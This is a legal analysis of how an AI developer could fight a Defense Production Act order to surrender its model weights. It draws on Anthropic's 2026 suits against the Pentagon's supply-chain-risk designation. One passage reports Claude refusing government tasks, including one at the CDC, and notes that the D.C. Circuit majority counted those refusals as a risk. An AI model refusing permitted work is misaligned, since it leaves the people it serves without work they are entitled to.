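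A company could still challenge the order in court if the President signed it himself. In May 2025, Harvard sued the Department of Homeland Security for revoking its right to host international students. President Trump then issued a proclamation barring those students from entering the country. Harvard challenged the proclamation itself, and a judge blocked officials from carrying it out, as Lawfare's *NRC v. Texas and Nonstatutory Review of Executive Action* recounts. A company can also bring an APA claim against the agency that carries out a presidential order. In both cases, the injunction would bind the officials who come to collect the weights, because courts are very reluctant to give orders to a President.

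The President's signature would also help the government. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a case about closing a naval shipyard, the Supreme Court held that a President who exceeds his authority under a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. It added that courts cannot review a claim that he broke a statute if that statute "commits the decision to the discretion of the President". The D.C. Circuit (2025) quoted this passage in an order. Government lawyers would argue that the DPA gives the President such discretion by letting him act as he "deems necessary".

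The developer has a good argument that *Dalton* is different. The President there plainly had the power to approve or reject a list of bases, and the challengers objected to how he reached his decision. The developer would dispute whether the President's discretion extends to model weights at all. But the D.C. Circuit has read *Dalton* broadly. In a case about withheld foreign aid, two of three judges refused to let grant recipients recast a statutory claim as a constitutional one, over Judge Pan's dissent, according to the Yale law blog Notice & Comment. A critic writing on the blog warns that officials could now escape review by pointing to any grant of discretion, "no matter how attenuated". So a developer facing a presidential order should build its case on the APA claim against the implementing agency, and it might prefer to sue in California.

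### What section 709 exempts from the APA

Section 709 of the DPA (50 U.S.C. § 4559) provides that a regulation issued under the DPA "shall not be subject to sections 551 through 559 of title 5". Those sections of the APA govern how agencies make rules and hold hearings. The exemption does not mention sections 701 to 706, which govern judicial review. It also covers only a "regulation", and the example order is a command to a single company.

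The history supports this reading. Until 1992, the DPA excluded all "functions exercised" under it from nearly the whole APA, which would have included the judicial review provisions. Congress then replaced that sentence with the present one. The government could argue that a regulation exempt from section 551 also escapes review, because the APA's review provisions take their definition of "agency action" from that section. But that would be a very indirect way for Congress to abolish judicial review. Even if a judge accepted the argument, it would protect only regulations, such as a Commerce rule declaring that weights are "materials".

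The government might invoke two other exceptions in the APA. One is for decisions that the law commits to an agency's discretion, and the Justice Department relies on it to argue that courts cannot review a finding of necessity. Even if that argument succeeded, courts could still review the scope of the power. The other is for "military authority exercised in the field in time of war", but an official in Washington writing to a company in California is not in the field.

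### Claims outside the APA

In an ultra vires claim, a plaintiff asks a court to stop officials from acting without legal power. Courts granted such claims long before Congress passed the APA in 1946. The steel companies used one against President Truman's seizure of their mills. The Supreme Court's decision in *NRC v. Texas* (2025) shows that these claims are rarely available when Congress has provided another way to sue.

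Congress required anyone suing over the Texas nuclear waste license to have been a party to the licensing proceeding. The challengers had not become parties, so they argued that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had acted ultra vires, or beyond its legal powers. The Court viewed such claims as unlikely to succeed. It held that a challenger must show that the agency went wholly outside its powers and did something that a statute expressly forbids, not just that it misread its powers. The claim is also unavailable if the challenger has another adequate route to court.

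The developer can also sue an official under the APA, so it would lose little. The strict test would matter only if a judge decided that the APA did not apply. A challenge to Version C, sole government custody, might then pass the test, because section 101(b) specifically forbids controlling civilian distribution without certain findings. A challenge to Version B, the delivered copy, would probably fail because nothing in the DPA specifically prohibits taking a copy. The requisition power lapsed in 1953, but that only removed an authority and did not add a prohibition.

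The test may be easier to meet if the order comes from the President himself. Lawfare argues that courts use the strict version only where Congress has limited review of an agency, and that they have been much more willing to hear claims against presidential action. ACLU-DC (2026) likewise argued in a May appeals court brief for the simpler standard from a 1902 case wherever the statute does not restrict review. Under that standard, the developer would only have to show that no law authorized the demand and that the demand invaded its rights.

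### When a threat is enough

Once an official signs the order, the developer clearly has standing, meaning a concrete injury that a court can remedy. If the official sends the order to the developer's cloud partner instead, the developer still has standing as the owner of the weights, but it may learn of the order late. Customers who lose their place in the queue under Version A could probably sue too.

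A threat is harder to challenge because courts ask whether a dispute is ripe, which depends on whether the legal issue is definite enough to decide and how much waiting would hurt. In *Trump v. New York* (2020), the Supreme Court refused to rule on a plan to leave some immigrants out of the count that divides House seats among the states, because nobody yet knew what the government would do. A suit over the Pentagon's February 2026 ultimatum to Anthropic would have had the same weakness. Officials did not specify what they would demand under the DPA, so a judge would have struggled to decide whether the Act allowed it.

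The developer's best argument for suing early is that officials can copy the weights within hours of arriving, so a later suit could come too late to stop them. A draft order, or a letter naming the statute and the files, would probably make the case ripe, but a television interview probably wouldn't.

### Suing first or waiting for the government to sue

The developer can sue as soon as it receives the order, without waiting for the government to enforce it. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the EPA had ordered an Idaho couple to restore land it considered protected wetland, with penalties growing daily. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the couple could challenge the order because it already imposed legal obligations, rejecting the EPA's argument that they had to wait until the agency sued them.

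The government can also go to court itself. Section 706 of the DPA (not to be confused with section 706 of the APA) lets the President ask a court to enforce compliance whenever he judges that someone has violated the Act or is about to. If he shows that this is so, an injunction or other order "shall be granted without bond". The developer would therefore have no bond, meaning money set aside to cover its losses, to claim against if the injunction proved wrong.

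The phrase "shall be granted" may still leave judges discretion. In *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944), the Supreme Court interpreted almost identical words in the wartime price-control law and held that judges kept their usual discretion. The developer could also defend itself by arguing that the order was invalid, since refusing an order that the DPA does not authorize does not violate the DPA. Congress has sometimes restricted that defense. During the Second World War, it required sellers to challenge price rules in a special court, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of sellers who had not done so, but section 706 contains no similar requirement.

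A developer that waits for the government to take it to court keeps the weights until a judge orders otherwise, and it does not need to win an injunction. The money problem described below also mostly affects plaintiffs. But a willful refusal can bring a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The fine is negligible for a frontier developer, so the main deterrent is the prospect of prison for the executive who refuses. The government may also send the order to the developer's cloud partner instead. Section 707 would shield the partner from liability for obeying, so the developer could not recover its losses from the partner.

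The first to file also tends to choose the court. The government can sue where the violation occurs or wherever the company does business, which for a large developer is almost anywhere. The developer can normally sue in its home district or in Washington, D.C. Most developers would therefore file on the first day and let the government respond with a section 706 claim in the same case. Only a temporary restraining order (TRO), not the filing itself, would stop the 72-hour clock.

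If the Act lapses on 11 December, a company that had already refused a demand could still face a suit or prosecution, because Section 706 preserves cases over earlier conduct. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list Section 706 among the Act's permanent provisions, so a defendant might argue that this section would expire too. That argument is weak, because a clause about what happens after the Act expires would then never take effect.

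### Why a lawful taking is hard to stop

The developer's natural complaint is that the government is taking its property. This can backfire, because the Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation".

The weights are almost certainly property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a chemical company challenged a law that let the EPA use and disclose research data the company had submitted to register its pesticides. The Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets, which are valuable business information that a company keeps confidential. It reasoned that the right to exclude others is central to a trade secret, so an owner loses the property once others may use it, even if the owner can still use it too. That reasoning closely fits Version B, in which the developer keeps its copy but loses exclusivity.

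But Monsanto did not get its injunction. The Supreme Court held that an owner cannot stop a taking for public use that is "duly authorized by law" if it can sue for compensation afterward. The Tucker Act already provided a way to do that, by sending most large money claims against the United States to the Court of Federal Claims. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Court let a Pennsylvania landowner go straight to federal court with her claim against a local rule opening private cemeteries to the public, but it confirmed that injunctions are generally unavailable as long as a way to obtain compensation exists.

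The rule applies only if the taking was authorized. In *Hooe v. United States* (1910), the Court held that when an official takes property without authority from Congress, the taking is not the government's act, and the Treasury need not pay for it. An owner in that position may have no claim for money, so it needs an injunction. This helped the steel companies in 1952, when the government argued that they could sue for damages later. The Court answered that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover for an unlawful seizure, and that the losses would be hard to measure.

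The meaning of the DPA determines both who wins and what the remedy is. If the Act authorizes Version B, the government gets the copy and the developer gets money, perhaps years later. If it doesn't, the developer has a strong claim to an injunction. A judge who finds the statutory question close, as it is for Version B, still has to choose between these results, because no ruling can keep the weights partly secret.

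The amount the government would owe for the weights also helps the developer argue for a narrow reading of the statute. In *Bell Atlantic v. FCC* (1994), the D.C. Circuit rejected an order that made telephone companies let competitors install equipment in their buildings. The order would have required compensation, and the court would not read general statutory language as committing the Treasury to pay without a clearer sign from Congress. The developer could argue that the more its weights are worth, the less likely it is that Congress authorized an official to buy them by order. The government would reply that Congress passed the DPA expecting the government to pay for compelled supplies.

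### The government's case for sending everything to the claims court

Government lawyers would first argue that the developer could still be compensated if the order were invalid. A recent case supports that argument, although the government lost it. After the Supreme Court ended the pandemic ban on evictions, landlords sued for compensation. The government argued that they could recover nothing because the health agency had acted without authority. In *Darby Development Co. v. United States* (2024), the Federal Circuit let the landlords' claims proceed. It reasoned that officials who act within their normal duties, on a good-faith reading of a statute, count as authorized for purposes of a compensation claim even if they misread the statute.

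*Darby* weakens the claim that compensation is unavailable. A district judge could conclude from it that the developer will be paid however the DPA is interpreted, and so needs no injunction. The APA gives this argument a textual basis, because it allows suits only where there is "no other adequate remedy in a court". But the argument should fail, because the APA also requires courts to set aside unlawful orders. In the dispute that led to *Darby*, the Supreme Court ended the eviction ban in 2021 because it was unlawful, and did not leave landlords to seek compensation instead.

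The government's other argument is that the dispute is really about a contract. In April 2025, the Supreme Court let the Education Department stop paying certain grants because the trial judge probably lacked jurisdiction. In August 2025, it did much the same for research grants from the National Institutes of Health. Notice & Comment explains that the Court saw these claims as essentially attempts to enforce promises of payment, which belong in the Court of Federal Claims. A DPA priority order works by making a company accept a contract, so the government would argue that the developer is trying to escape a contract.

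Judges decide such disputes with a test from *Megapulse v. Lewis* (D.C. Circuit, 1982), which depends on the source of the right the plaintiff asserts and the kind of relief it wants. Both favor the developer. Its right to keep the weights secret comes from property law and the limits of the DPA, and it wants to keep a file rather than collect a payment. The facts of *Megapulse* favor the developer even more than the test does. A company sued to stop the Coast Guard from releasing its confidential technical data, and the court let the case stay in district court even though the company also had contracts with the Coast Guard.

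The claims court also could hardly order officials not to copy a model, which is the relief the developer needs. Even in an ordinary contract case, the court cannot order a party to perform the contract, according to Columbia Law School's *Court of Federal Claims* (2025).

The law on grants has since moved somewhat toward plaintiffs. On 4 August 2026, the full D.C. Circuit ruled 6–4 against the EPA's cancellation of about $20 billion in climate grants, a case the government had argued belonged in the claims court, as JURIST's *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration wrongly terminated climate funds* (2026) reported. The decision is only a page long and leaves much open, according to Columbia Law School's *A Big Win in Few Words* (2026), and the court suspended its judgment so that the EPA could go to the Supreme Court. On 2 November, Citibank, which holds the money, asked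 the justices to take the case, according to the Climate Litigation Database. That month the Court also declined to hear a dispute over research grants at the University of California, CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* (2026) reported. A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, so the issue remains unsettled.

Another August ruling made a distinction that would help the developer. Guillén (2026), in *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*, reported that a federal appeals court had blocked a mass freeze on grants but held that agencies could not be forced to pay them out. An order forbidding officials to take the weights is like the order blocking the freeze, because it stops officials from acting and costs the Treasury nothing.

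The developer can still weaken its position by signing a purchase order for the weights or arguing mainly from the terms of an existing Pentagon contract, because either makes its case look more like a contract dispute. A developer that complies under pressure should therefore protest in writing and avoid signing anything that sets out agreed terms. It should also ask the government's lawyers to concede, in the district court, that the claims court could hear a later claim for compensation. They don't always concede this. In the Federal Circuit's *112 Genesee Street, LLC v. US* (2026), more than three hundred restaurants and other businesses sued in the claims court over unpaid pandemic grants, and the government argued, unsuccessfully, that the Tucker Act did not cover their claims.

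### Version B by each route

In the district court, the developer would sue the official and the department under the APA and ask the judge to set the order aside because the DPA does not cover weights. It would plead a taking only as a fallback, because if it led with the claim that the government is taking its property without payment, the government would answer that payment is coming. The judge would then have to reach at least a preliminary view of the DPA within days, because that view determines whether money is an acceptable substitute for blocking the order. The developer would still have to meet the rest of the test for an injunction.

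If the judge thinks the order is probably lawful and refuses to block it, the developer hands over the copy and can then seek compensation in the Court of Federal Claims. There, it has to proceed on the assumption that the order was lawful. A separate statute also generally bars that court from hearing a claim filed while a suit over the same facts is pending elsewhere, so the developer must finish or drop its challenge to the order before filing. It has six years to file, which is usually enough time to finish the challenge.

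The government might then deny that it owes anything. In *Monsanto*, the Court found no taking of data submitted after 1978, when the law clearly allowed disclosure, because Monsanto had accepted those terms in exchange for permission to sell its pesticides. Government lawyers could argue that every AI developer built its business knowing about the DPA. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a demand that growers hand over raisins, the Court refused to treat selling an ordinary product as a special privilege that the government can grant in exchange for property. The developer should win this point, especially since nobody had used the DPA to take weights before the developer trained its model.

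### Pricing a copy when the owner keeps the original

Compensation is normally fair market value on the day of the taking, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. It is based on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain, so the developer gets no share of the benefit if the copy saves the power grid. Nor can the developer charge a price inflated by the emergency. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), about a tugboat the government took during the Second World War, the Court excluded the extra value that the government's own wartime demand had created.

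A court would more likely base compensation on how much value the weights lost when the government got a copy than on the cost of training the model, because the developer still has the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model is worth $20 billion while nobody else has it. If the developer would have earned $300 million a year selling the government access, and the model would have stayed competitive for two years, the lost business comes to $600 million. Suppose the government's copy also adds a 5 percent chance of a leak that would destroy the model's whole value. That risk reduces the model's expected value by another $1 billion, for a total loss of $1.6 billion.

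The government would dispute these numbers by calling the leak speculative and arguing that its network is safer than the developer's. It would also object that owners usually cannot recover business profits lost as a side effect of a taking. The developer would answer that it is using the profits only to show what a buyer would pay for exclusive control, since a trade secret has little value without it. The chance of a leak affects the total most and is the hardest figure to prove, because evidence about the security of the government's network would probably be classified.

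A court might prefer to base compensation on a hypothetical license. When the government uses a patented invention without permission, the owner's only remedy against it is money in the claims court, and judges often calculate a reasonable royalty by estimating what the two sides would have agreed to. For weights, that would be the price of a license for the government's internal use. The developer has never sold such a license, but its contracts with cloud partners that host the model could provide a rough comparison. The government would like this method because it can leave out most of the risk of a leak. The developer would insist that no sensible seller would license its weights without charging for that risk.

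If the leak then happened, the developer might not be able to claim compensation again. The government would argue that the first award had already covered the risk, or that a leak is an accident and not a taking. The developer would then have to rely on the law on official negligence, which has many exceptions. So the developer should claim for the risk at the start, even if the amount looks like guesswork.

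The other versions are simpler. Version A has a published price, so money is an adequate remedy and an injunction is unlikely. Customers who wait longer would probably get nothing from the government. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had taken a steel company's entire output for the First World War, and the Court held that the government had not also taken the contract of a customer who lost its delivery. In Version C the developer loses the whole asset, so the court would value the model itself. A claim of $20 billion would give a judge one more reason to doubt that Congress had left the decision to an official.

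## What Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon show

In 2026, two federal courts reviewed the Pentagon's decision to treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk and reached opposite results within a month. A district judge in California ruled in August that officials had punished the company for its speech. The D.C. Circuit ruled in September that the officials had made a lawful security decision. These are the closest court cases to a dispute over the example order, but in them the Pentagon was refusing to buy from Anthropic, not forcing it to deliver anything.

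### One decision under two statutes

When the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic to accept its contract terms expired on 27 February, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced on social media that the department would designate the company a supply chain risk. He also said that no military contractor could do any business with it. Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeals brief, Hegseth had made two designations, each under a different law.

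The first law, section 3252 of Title 10, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems to reduce the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" them. Congress did not assign challenges under this law to a particular court, so Anthropic could sue in a district court near its headquarters.

The second law, section 4713 of Title 41, dates from 2018 and defines the risk more broadly. The risk can come from "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Congress allowed only the D.C. Circuit to review exclusions under this law. A company has 60 days after notice to file there, according to Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026).

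Anthropic filed in both courts on 9 March.

| Date in 2026 | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues | Anthropic files its petition |
| 11 March | | Anthropic asks for an emergency stay |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin grants a preliminary injunction | |
| 2 April | The government appeals to the Ninth Circuit | |
| 8 April | | The court denies the stay but speeds up the case |
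| 19 May | | The judges hear argument |
| 30 July | Lin hears argument on final judgment | |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims | |
| 25 September | | The court rules for the government, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |

### The first month

Lin took 17 days to block the government's actions. Her opinion, reposted online as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, found that they were probably unlawful and were causing irreparable harm. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California barred the agencies from carrying out those actions, but the Pentagon could still stop using Claude by ordinary lawful means. The government appealed without asking for an emergency stay, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

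The lawsuit also made the government narrow its position. Hegseth's post had barred contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Justice Department told Lin that they could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. An official who demanded sole custody of a model (Version C) might similarly retreat to demanding a copy (Version B) once government lawyers had to defend the order in court.

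The D.C. Circuit initially ruled against Anthropic without deciding the legal questions, which it called "novel and difficult." It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, since the company could not recover lost revenue even if it won. But it considered that harm "primarily financial" and found no sign that the company had stopped speaking out. It also cited evidence that refusing the Pentagon had brought the company good publicity.

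The judges weighed this harm to "a single private company" against the military's needs during an active conflict. They did not want to make the Pentagon keep using a supplier it no longer wanted. So one designation was blocked while the other stayed in force, and contractors still could not use Anthropic's models on defense contracts, as MeriTalk reported.

Both sides in a dispute over weights could use that order. The developer would point out that blocking Version B would not force a supplier on the military, which would just go without the copy. The government would quote the court's reluctance to manage "how, and through whom" the Pentagon gets vital AI technology, which applies to a demand for weights at least as well as to a canceled contract.

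### What Judge Lin decided

Lin's final ruling is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She decided the case without a trial because the important facts were undisputed.

Her main finding was that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. A company making this claim must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the action. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same even without the speech.

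Much of the evidence came from the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In the Pentagon's only written analysis, a four-page memo, its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, wrote that the risk had grown partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government argued that it had objected only to Anthropic's contract terms. Lin answered that the company's limits on military use had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave it a Top Secret clearance and praised its work. Officials first mentioned a supply chain risk after the dispute became public.

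She also held that Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition. In her view, section 3252 covers covert sabotage, and a supplier that openly insists on a contract term is not an "adversary". The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its records did not show that it had considered milder measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, instead of from the intelligence official that the department's rules require.

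Lin also found that the decision was arbitrary, because the government kept changing its reasons. On 17 March, Michael warned in a court declaration that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. A week later, a second declaration covered only the risk from future updates. By then Anthropic had given evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model running on the Pentagon's systems. The government never rebutted that evidence.

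Lin ruled that due process required the government to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. Officials had shown no urgency, and the company could easily have corrected their mistake about how its technology works.

Anthropic lost its ultra vires claim against the President's order that all agencies stop using its products. Lin found that Anthropic's passing mentions of several procurement statutes were not enough to show that the President had exceeded his powers. That loss is another reason to base a challenge to a weights order on the APA. Lin also dismissed claims against agencies that had done nothing or had taken only interim steps.

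The harm was large and fairly well documented. Anthropic estimated that it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns. Lin treated the violation of constitutional rights as irreparable in itself, so she did not have to decide whether money could compensate for lost sales.

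The judge concluded that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to vacatur (cancellation of the agency's action). She refused the government's request for a seven-day pause. But she noted that the Ninth Circuit had once left an unlawful agency action in place because canceling it could have caused regional blackouts. Government lawyers defending the example order would certainly cite that case. The developer could answer that the attack caused the blackout, and that priority access (Version A) would let engineers use the model without a copy.

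### The D.C. Circuit's answer

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit rejected all of Anthropic's claims. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, held that the Pentagon had enough evidence of a risk that section 4713 covers. He relied on some of the events that Lin had considered unimportant.

One was a disagreement over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas. Katsas thought this had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as intended. Lin had said that an Anthropic executive questioned one use of the model, but that the company then did nothing to stop it and told the Pentagon it had no objection.

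The judges also disagreed about Claude's refusals of government tasks, which the majority counted as evidence of risk. Lin had examined one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked quickly to fix the problem.

On retaliation, the majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found that the speech had not caused the exclusion. In the passages reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority relied on the timing. Anthropic had called for limits on AI for years while the Pentagon gave it more work, and officials acted only after the company refused a contract term. Katsas wrote that heated rhetoric like Hegseth's "seldom provides a sound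 basis" for judging whether an executive action is lawful.

The due process claim failed because the Pentagon had told Anthropic promptly about the exclusion and then let it respond. Section 4713 allows officials to delay notice when they find an urgent security need. A hearing afterward is still useful to most companies, because a court can restore their right to compete for contracts, but it would do little for a developer that had already handed over its weights.

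Judge Henderson dissented. She concluded that the statute did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not reach the First Amendment claim.

The different definitions explain part of the split between the courts. An American company that openly restricts its product fits more easily under "any person" and "manipulate" than under "adversary" and "subvert". But the courts also disagreed about how much evidence a security judgment needs. Lin wanted a specific reason to suspect sabotage, while the majority thought it enough that the Pentagon could not be sure how the model would behave.

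Anthropic's rehearing petition was still pending at the D.C. Circuit in mid-November. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse predicts that the petition will succeed, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive. The section 4713 exclusion stands until the full court acts, and Lin's judgment covers only the other designation and the February directives.

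### Two doctrines that hardly appeared

Neither Lin's 59-page judgment nor the D.C. Circuit's April order cites *Loper Bright* or the major questions doctrine, and the majority's summary of its September holdings doesn't mention them. These omissions aren't enough to show that the appeals court rejected either argument.

Both courts still interpreted the law much as *Loper Bright* requires. Lin read section 3252 herself, using its text and a Senate report, and said she would have reached the same result even with "maximum deference". According to Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, the D.C. Circuit majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling. Frazier thinks Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. In a case over model weights, a judge could read the word "materials" just as broadly.

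The major questions doctrine was less useful to Anthropic, since choosing suppliers is one of the most ordinary things an agency does. Even so, Lin objected to the government's "breathtakingly broad" reading because it would have made the limits in section 3252 meaningless. A developer could make the same objection to Version C, which would leave little of the DPA's limits on controlling the civilian market.

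### A retaliation claim against a weights order

A retaliation claim would be worth adding to a challenge to the example order because it does not depend on what the DPA means. Even if Congress left the finding of necessity entirely to the official, the official could not use that finding to punish speech. The developer could also use evidence from outside the government's official file. Lin considered both sworn statements about private meetings and an email that Michael sent Anthropic the day after the Pentagon formally declared the company a security risk, saying they were "very close" to a deal.

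The developer would have one advantage over Anthropic, because an order backed by criminal penalties is much more clearly a command than the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic were. Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or customer than when it uses its power to command the public. Lin decided that the Pentagon had gone beyond a customer's role because it tried to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic. The government might reply that a DPA priority order is a kind of purchase, but refusing an ordinary customer's order is not a crime.

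Causation would be much harder to prove, because a real attack on the power grid gives officials an obvious reason to act. The developer would need evidence that officials chose it for its views, such as hostile posts from the same week or a rival with an equally good model that received no order. Under the D.C. Circuit's approach, even that might not be enough if the developer had also just refused a contract. Lin's approach is more favorable to the developer, because it makes the government prove that it would have issued the order anyway. But Lin's ruling does not bind other judges, and a win on this claim might not last, because different officials could issue the same order with a better record.

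Informal statements can also help a company get into court. Lin treated Hegseth's social media post as a final agency action that a company could challenge under the APA, because it ordered contractors to comply immediately. The government conceded that no statute authorized that part of the post and argued that Hegseth could not have meant it literally. If an official posted that a named developer must hand over its weights by Friday, the developer could sue without waiting for a formal letter.

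Lin also treated the February threat to use the DPA as evidence, reasoning that officials who thought of declaring Anthropic essential to national security could not really have believed it was a saboteur. If the government ordered Anthropic to hand over Claude as necessary for the national defense, the company would make the same argument in reverse, asking why the Pentagon had spent most of 2026 removing Claude.

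### Developer control as an argument for custody

The government has a good answer to that question, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling supports it. Officials could say they never doubted Claude's abilities and objected only to Anthropic's control over it. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a model the military depends on. If that control is the risk, the government can remove the risk by either dropping the supplier or taking the model.

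The ruling supports only the first of these. Section 4713 expressly lets agencies exclude a risky supplier, but nothing in it lets them acquire the supplier's property. It also requires agencies to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and taking a company's model is far more intrusive than not buying it. A lawyer could cite the decision to show that the government has a serious reason for wanting the weights, but not that it has the power to take them.

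Taking a copy would also solve only part of the problem. At the May argument, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A copy would be just as hard for the government to understand. It would also keep the restrictions the developer trained into it until government engineers retrained it. The D.C. Circuit noted in April that the Pentagon relies on Anthropic for regular updates. A single copy would soon be out of date, so officials would probably demand every new version.

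Lin's findings on the technology help the developer here. If the company cannot change or switch off a model already running on military systems, the government has much less need for its own copy to guard against interference. But the findings could also hurt the developer, because Lin described Anthropic's role as "providing the model" to the Pentagon or its main contractor. Government lawyers would quote that phrase against a developer that refused an order by claiming it had never supplied its weights to anyone. The developer would have to show that its customers could run the model without being able to copy it, a question Lin had no reason to decide.

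## The first weeks of an injunction fight

Judge Lin took 17 days to block the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic, while the example order gives a developer three days. Under Version B, the delivered copy, the developer needs a judge to block the order before anyone has had time to study the DPA properly, and must then keep that protection through every appeal. One gap in protection would be enough for the government to get the copy, because a one-terabyte file crosses a 10-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes at full speed.

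### The steel seizure as a timetable

President Truman's seizure of the steel industry during the Korean War is the best guide to how quickly such a case would move. On 8 April 1952, hours before a national strike, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Korman's primer on the case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, recounts that lawyers for two companies were outside a judge's home with a written motion less than an hour after Truman finished his broadcast announcing the seizure.

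| Date in 1952 | Days after the seizure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | 0 | Truman orders the seizure |
| 9 April | 1 | Judge Holtzoff refuses a TRO |
| 24–25 April | 16–17 | Judge Pine hears the motions for a preliminary injunction |
| 29–30 April | 21–22 | Pine rules for the companies and issues the injunction; the appeals court suspends it, 5–4 |
| 3 May | 25 | The Supreme Court takes the case and keeps the injunction suspended, on a condition |
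| 12 May | 34 | The justices hear argument |
| 2 June | 55 | The Supreme Court rules against the seizure, 6–3 |

The companies won, but the government held the mills for nearly all of those 55 days. The companies could tolerate that because they got the mills back. A developer on the same schedule would lose exclusive control of its weights in the first week, and winning in the eighth week could not restore it.

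Judge Alexander Holtzoff's first-day refusal to block the steel seizure is the ruling a developer should study most closely. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), he wrote that the companies had to show both that the seizure was illegal and that they needed such a drastic remedy, and he thought they did not need it. Each company's president was still running its plants, now as operating manager for the government. The companies feared harsher steps later, but Holtzoff told them to come back if that happened. Government lawyers had also conceded that the companies could sue for money whether or not the seizure was lawful. Holtzoff also did not want to block what was in effect an order of the President.

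Most of this reasoning favors an AI developer. Under Version B the harsh step comes first, and returning to court afterward would be almost useless. The example order also comes from an official rather than the President. But the government could make the same concession about money, and a cautious judge might find it just as reassuring.

### Hours 0 to 72

In the Supreme Court case *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the steel companies obeyed "under protest" and sued. Under Version B, obeying means delivering the weights file. Willfully refusing risks a $10,000 fine and a year in prison under 50 U.S.C. § 4513.

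In criminal law, "willfully" usually means the person knew the conduct was unlawful. Prosecutors would therefore have trouble convicting executives who openly asked a judge whether the order was valid, though few executives would want to risk prosecution. The developer can also ask the judge for protection from penalties that build up during the case. In *Oklahoma Operating Co. v. Love* (1920), about a laundry that challenged a state limit on its prices, the Supreme Court held that a company with reasonable grounds for its challenge should not face such penalties, even if it lost. A judge might hesitate to extend that rule to a federal prosecution.

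The developer can also prepare the weights for delivery without handing them over. It can put an encrypted copy on a drive, keep the key, offer priority access (Version A) immediately, and promise in writing to hand over the key if the court upholds the order. That makes a charge of willful refusal harder to prove and shortens any delay the government could blame on the lawsuit. But executives should be careful about what they tell their cloud partner, because the DPA rules in the eCFR forbid soliciting or influencing others to break them.

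The developer should then ask the court for two kinds of relief. One is a temporary restraining order (TRO) under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, forbidding officials to collect or copy the weights. It can last up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it for another 14 for good cause. In extreme cases, Rule 65 lets a judge act before hearing from the government, but with three days available, most judges would want to hear both sides. In 1952, Judge Walter Bastian refused to consider the steel companies' motion on the night they brought it and set a hearing for 11:30 the next morning.

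The other is a stay under section 705 of the APA (not the DPA's section 705, which covers information). The APA provision lets a court postpone the effective date of an agency's action, or preserve the parties' rights, while the case continues. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a deportation case, the Supreme Court explained that an injunction directs someone's conduct, while a stay temporarily suspends the source of the authority to act.

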